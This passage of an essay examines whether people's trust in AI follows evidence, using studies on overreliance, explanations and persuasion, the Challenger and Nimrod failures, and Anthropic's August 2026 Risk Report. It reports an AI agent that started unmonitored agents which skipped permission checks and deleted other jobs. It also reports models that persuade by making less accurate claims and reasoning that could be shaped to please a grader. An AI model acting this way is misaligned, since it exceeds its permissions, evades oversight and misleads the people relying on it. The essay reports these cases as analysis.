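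People without medical training have even less basis for judging medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI system. Participants could not reliably tell which were which. AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate still got about the same ratings for validity and trustworthiness as answers from doctors.

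But people don't believe everything a chatbot says. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Some users left out important details, but in many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition and the user didn't include it in the final answer.

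Together, these experiments suggest that people mainly struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. Advising everyone to trust AI less would not help with this, because people would then reject more good answers along with the bad ones.

### Explanations, wording and labels

When a language model explained its answers, people relied more on both its correct and incorrect answers, even though they could look for mistakes in the explanations. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found this in a test with 308 people, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

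Whether such an effect is harmful depends on how much it raises acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of a system's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90 and 60 per cent. People then accept more right answers. But if the system is right four times in five, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 11 to 14 per cent, because explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers by half and of right answers by only an eighth.

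The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its answers, people became better at judging which answers were right.

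*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Such wording is useful only if the model expresses more doubt when its answer is less likely to be right. If a developer trained its model to sound unsure about everything, people would become more cautious but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

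Labels are closer to safety claims because they describe the system rather than a single answer. The evidence on them is mixed. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI, whether the stakes were low or high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024) that seals generally made no difference, except that people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the system more.

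Paying attention to who issued a seal is sensible, because a seal is evidence of safety only if the issuer would refuse it to most unsafe systems. The participants could not find out how often these issuers refused anyone, so the experiments measured the effect of a label on people who could not tell whether the system deserved it. Most buyers of AI products would be in the same position.

### From a few good answers to the next task

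Most people judge a chatbot by the answers they have already seen, much as Clifford's shipowner judged his ship by its earlier voyages, and guess from those answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how someone or something had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

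These inferences work fairly well when they are about people. Someone who can solve a difficult physics problem can almost certainly do long division. Language models have a different pattern of strengths, so the same inference can fail. When the study penalised mistakes heavily, some larger models did worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. The larger models were better overall, but their good answers encouraged people to use them on questions the models got wrong.

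*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes a related mistake. People took an AI system's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that it was bad at everything, and its success on a task that humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good at everything. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, some unhelpful answers were further than others from anything a person would have said. These answers damaged parents' trust more and made them less likely to use the chatbot again, even though they were no less helpful than the others.

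The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily improve people's guesses. A model that rarely fails gives its users few chances to learn where it fails, so they may keep assuming it has the same weaknesses as a person. Computational reliabilists would say that these users lack good reasons to think the system reliable at a new task, however well it did on earlier ones.

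### Persuasion

People can also use AI to deliberately change other people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

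Both studies measured political views or donations, not beliefs about AI, so they don't show that a chatbot could talk people into believing that it is safe. People may have firmer views about a tool they use every day than about an economic policy, or they may be more suspicious of a chatbot that praises itself.

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, as one would hope if people follow evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People were responding to what looked like evidence, and most of them had no quick way to check it.

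If a chatbot could persuade people of true and false claims equally often, the fact that it had persuaded someone would be no evidence that the claim was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). The same applies to a skilled human advocate, but few people talk to one for an hour every day.

### Fluent answers and checking

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) offer an explanation for several of these results. They start with the move from search engines to chatbots. A search engine returns a list of documents that the user has to compare and judge, whereas a chatbot returns one well-written answer that smooths over disagreements between its sources. The user can still check that answer but doesn't have to. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they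 know something without having done any of the work of finding out.

This is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits the finding that longer explanations make people more confident without being more accurate. It also fits the results of *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), in which Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test. Participants scored about three points better than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done, which suggests that teaching people about AI may not be enough to make their trust more accurate.

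Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also make the stronger, and doubtful, claim that language models have nothing inside them that distinguishes a true sentence from a false one. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found patterns of internal activity in language models that separate true statements from false ones, at least for simple facts. The argument about readers doesn't depend on this claim, because a reader who never checks an answer will be misled if it is wrong, whatever happened inside the model.

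The comparison with search engines also makes search users seem slightly more careful than they were, since many used to read only the first result. And skipping a check can be reasonable. Someone who has checked a chatbot's answers about grammar fifty times and found them right has grounds for accepting the next one. The danger comes when they also accept its answers on subjects where they have never checked any.

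### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Organisations have more time and expertise than a person with a chatbot, and they can keep records. They also develop habits, which can bring their beliefs closest to what Peirce called tenacity, holding on to an opinion and turning away from whatever might disturb it. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

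The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers had found some on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and decided the safety margin was large enough, and the flights continued. Later damage no longer surprised them, and when it was worse, it was only slightly worse than what they had already accepted.

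Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation see something that departs from their own standard, find a reason to accept it, and gradually come to treat it as normal. Nobody has to break a rule or hide anything. In her account, NASA's managers followed their procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to their schedule.

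The shuttle's record gave them less support than they thought. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. There had been 24 flights without a disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of such a run was:

0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

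If the managers were right, the probability of 24 safe flights was almost 1. Those flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a ratio of only about 1.3.

The record also contained a warning about cold weather. Heat damage to the rings had occurred in four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above and in every colder launch. The night before the Challenger launch, with near-freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The usual rule was that someone had to show a flight was safe, but by then people who wanted to delay one had to prove it was dangerous.

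NASA's engineers had plenty of evidence, because they examined the damaged rings after each flight and wrote reports about them. But they compared the damage with what they had accepted last time and not with the original design. This is not quite tenacity, which Peirce illustrated with a friend who wanted him to avoid a newspaper that might change his mind.

### The Nimrod safety case

A written safety argument makes people state their standard and show that the system meets it, which ought to protect against this, but it didn't for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked on to a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

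BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, had finished a safety case for it about two years before the crash. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. More than 40 per cent of the hazards it listed were still open, and about 30 per cent had no risk rating. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, had supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it.

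Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Three organisations had endorsed the safety case, so an outsider applying Goldman's list would have found agreement between experts, formal qualifications and an excellent record. But all three relied on the same assumption. The document would have looked much the same whether or not the aircraft was safe, so it was hardly evidence of safety. Its main effect was probably to make people less likely to inspect the pipes.

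### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

AI developers haven't been operating for nearly as long as the Nimrod had, but people already assume their safeguards are working. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms its contractors use. The Next Web reports that the gap began in May 2025, when the company first released models with these filters, and lasted until April 2026.

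About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, but many of the suppliers could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that the filters were meant to stop. A setting intended for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the filters and the record of anything they would have flagged. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, gives the same dates and numbers.

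For those eleven months, staff who looked at the records would have seen no sign of misuse on these platforms, however much there was. Seeing none was therefore not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". When it searched the old conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

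Anthropic's weakness was assuming that a safeguard worked because there was no sign that it didn't. This differs from normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense, because NASA's engineers saw the damaged rings and came to accept them, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the filters were off. Anthropic's staff seem to act quickly on the problems they know about. When the company learned in April, from an outside tip, that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, it cut them off within 90 minutes.

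Other failures in the report look more like habit. An employee gave an AI agent a broad task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start others that skipped the usual permission checks and ran unmonitored. People found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

Anthropic also tries to keep the reasoning its models write out from affecting their scores in training, because otherwise a model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that this reasoning had accidentally affected scores in several recent models, including in an estimated 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The company had believed more than once that it had removed almost all the causes, and then found more, so the belief that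 the last cause is gone now deserves less confidence than it did at first.

The closest parallel to the shuttle may be Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to apply to models that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now requires a model to be able to substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web notes that, according to the report, current models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was vague, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to replace it. But an organisation slowly getting used to a danger would also find good reasons to change the threshold just as its models reached it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do this whenever a model crosses a threshold without seeming harmful, and argues that they should need much stronger grounds for loosening a rule when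 a model is about to break it.

Anthropic published all this and corrected its own earlier rating. Neither happened with the Nimrod safety case. Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about, which is the right inference.

### Where trust did adjust

There is good evidence that people change their minds when they see a system fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose between the model and a human forecaster. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it. They were often wrong to reject it, because many had also seen it do better than the human.

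Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023) had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. After a few confident but wrong answers, people trusted the system much less, and their trust took a long time to recover. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019) told people how accurate a model was and then showed them its results. The stated accuracy affected people's trust less after they had seen the results.

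In all these experiments, people found out quickly whether each answer was right. Ordinary users often don't, and even if they did, they could learn little about rare harms from experience. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and another does so once in a million. Someone who has 1,000 conversations with the first has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing dangerous advice. With the second, the chance is 99.9 per cent. A user who has seen no dangerous advice in 1,000 conversations therefore has almost no evidence about which chatbot they are using, although the first gives dangerous advice a hundred times as often.

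People's trust is therefore likely to follow the evidence best for mistakes that are common and easy to see. For rare or hidden harms, they depend on what others tell them. The experiments on explanations and labels give little reason to think that people can distinguish a well-supported assurance from a badly supported one.

### Measuring calibration

A person's confidence is well calibrated if the things they are 90 per cent sure of turn out true about 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has properly measured how well calibrated people are about AI safety claims. Researchers could start with systems whose failure rates are known from long use, and ask people to estimate those rates after reading a report on each one. They would pay people for accurate estimates, so that answers reflected real beliefs rather than general feelings about AI.

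The reports would vary independently in evidence and style. Some would describe strong evidence, such as a severe test by an independent evaluator, and others weak evidence, such as a short survey of the developer's staff. Some would be long, confident and well written, and others short and plain. If people's estimates changed a lot with the quality of the evidence and little with the style, their trust would be following the evidence. The work on explanations suggests that style would matter a good deal, but those experiments were about answers to questions, and people may read a safety report more carefully. The same test would be worth running on journalists, regulators and investors, since many people rely on their judgement.

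In everyday use, organisations could compare when people accept a system's answers with when those answers are right. A hospital could record how often its doctors overrule a diagnostic system when it is correct and when it is mistaken. If the two rates are about the same, the doctors' checks are no better than chance at catching its mistakes.

Organisations can test their own beliefs about safeguards more directly by switching one off in a controlled setting and timing how long people take to notice. They can also write down in advance which results would make them stop, and publish any later change to that list along with the results that preceded it. Outsiders could then see whether a company changed its standard for a good reason or only because it had got used to failing it.
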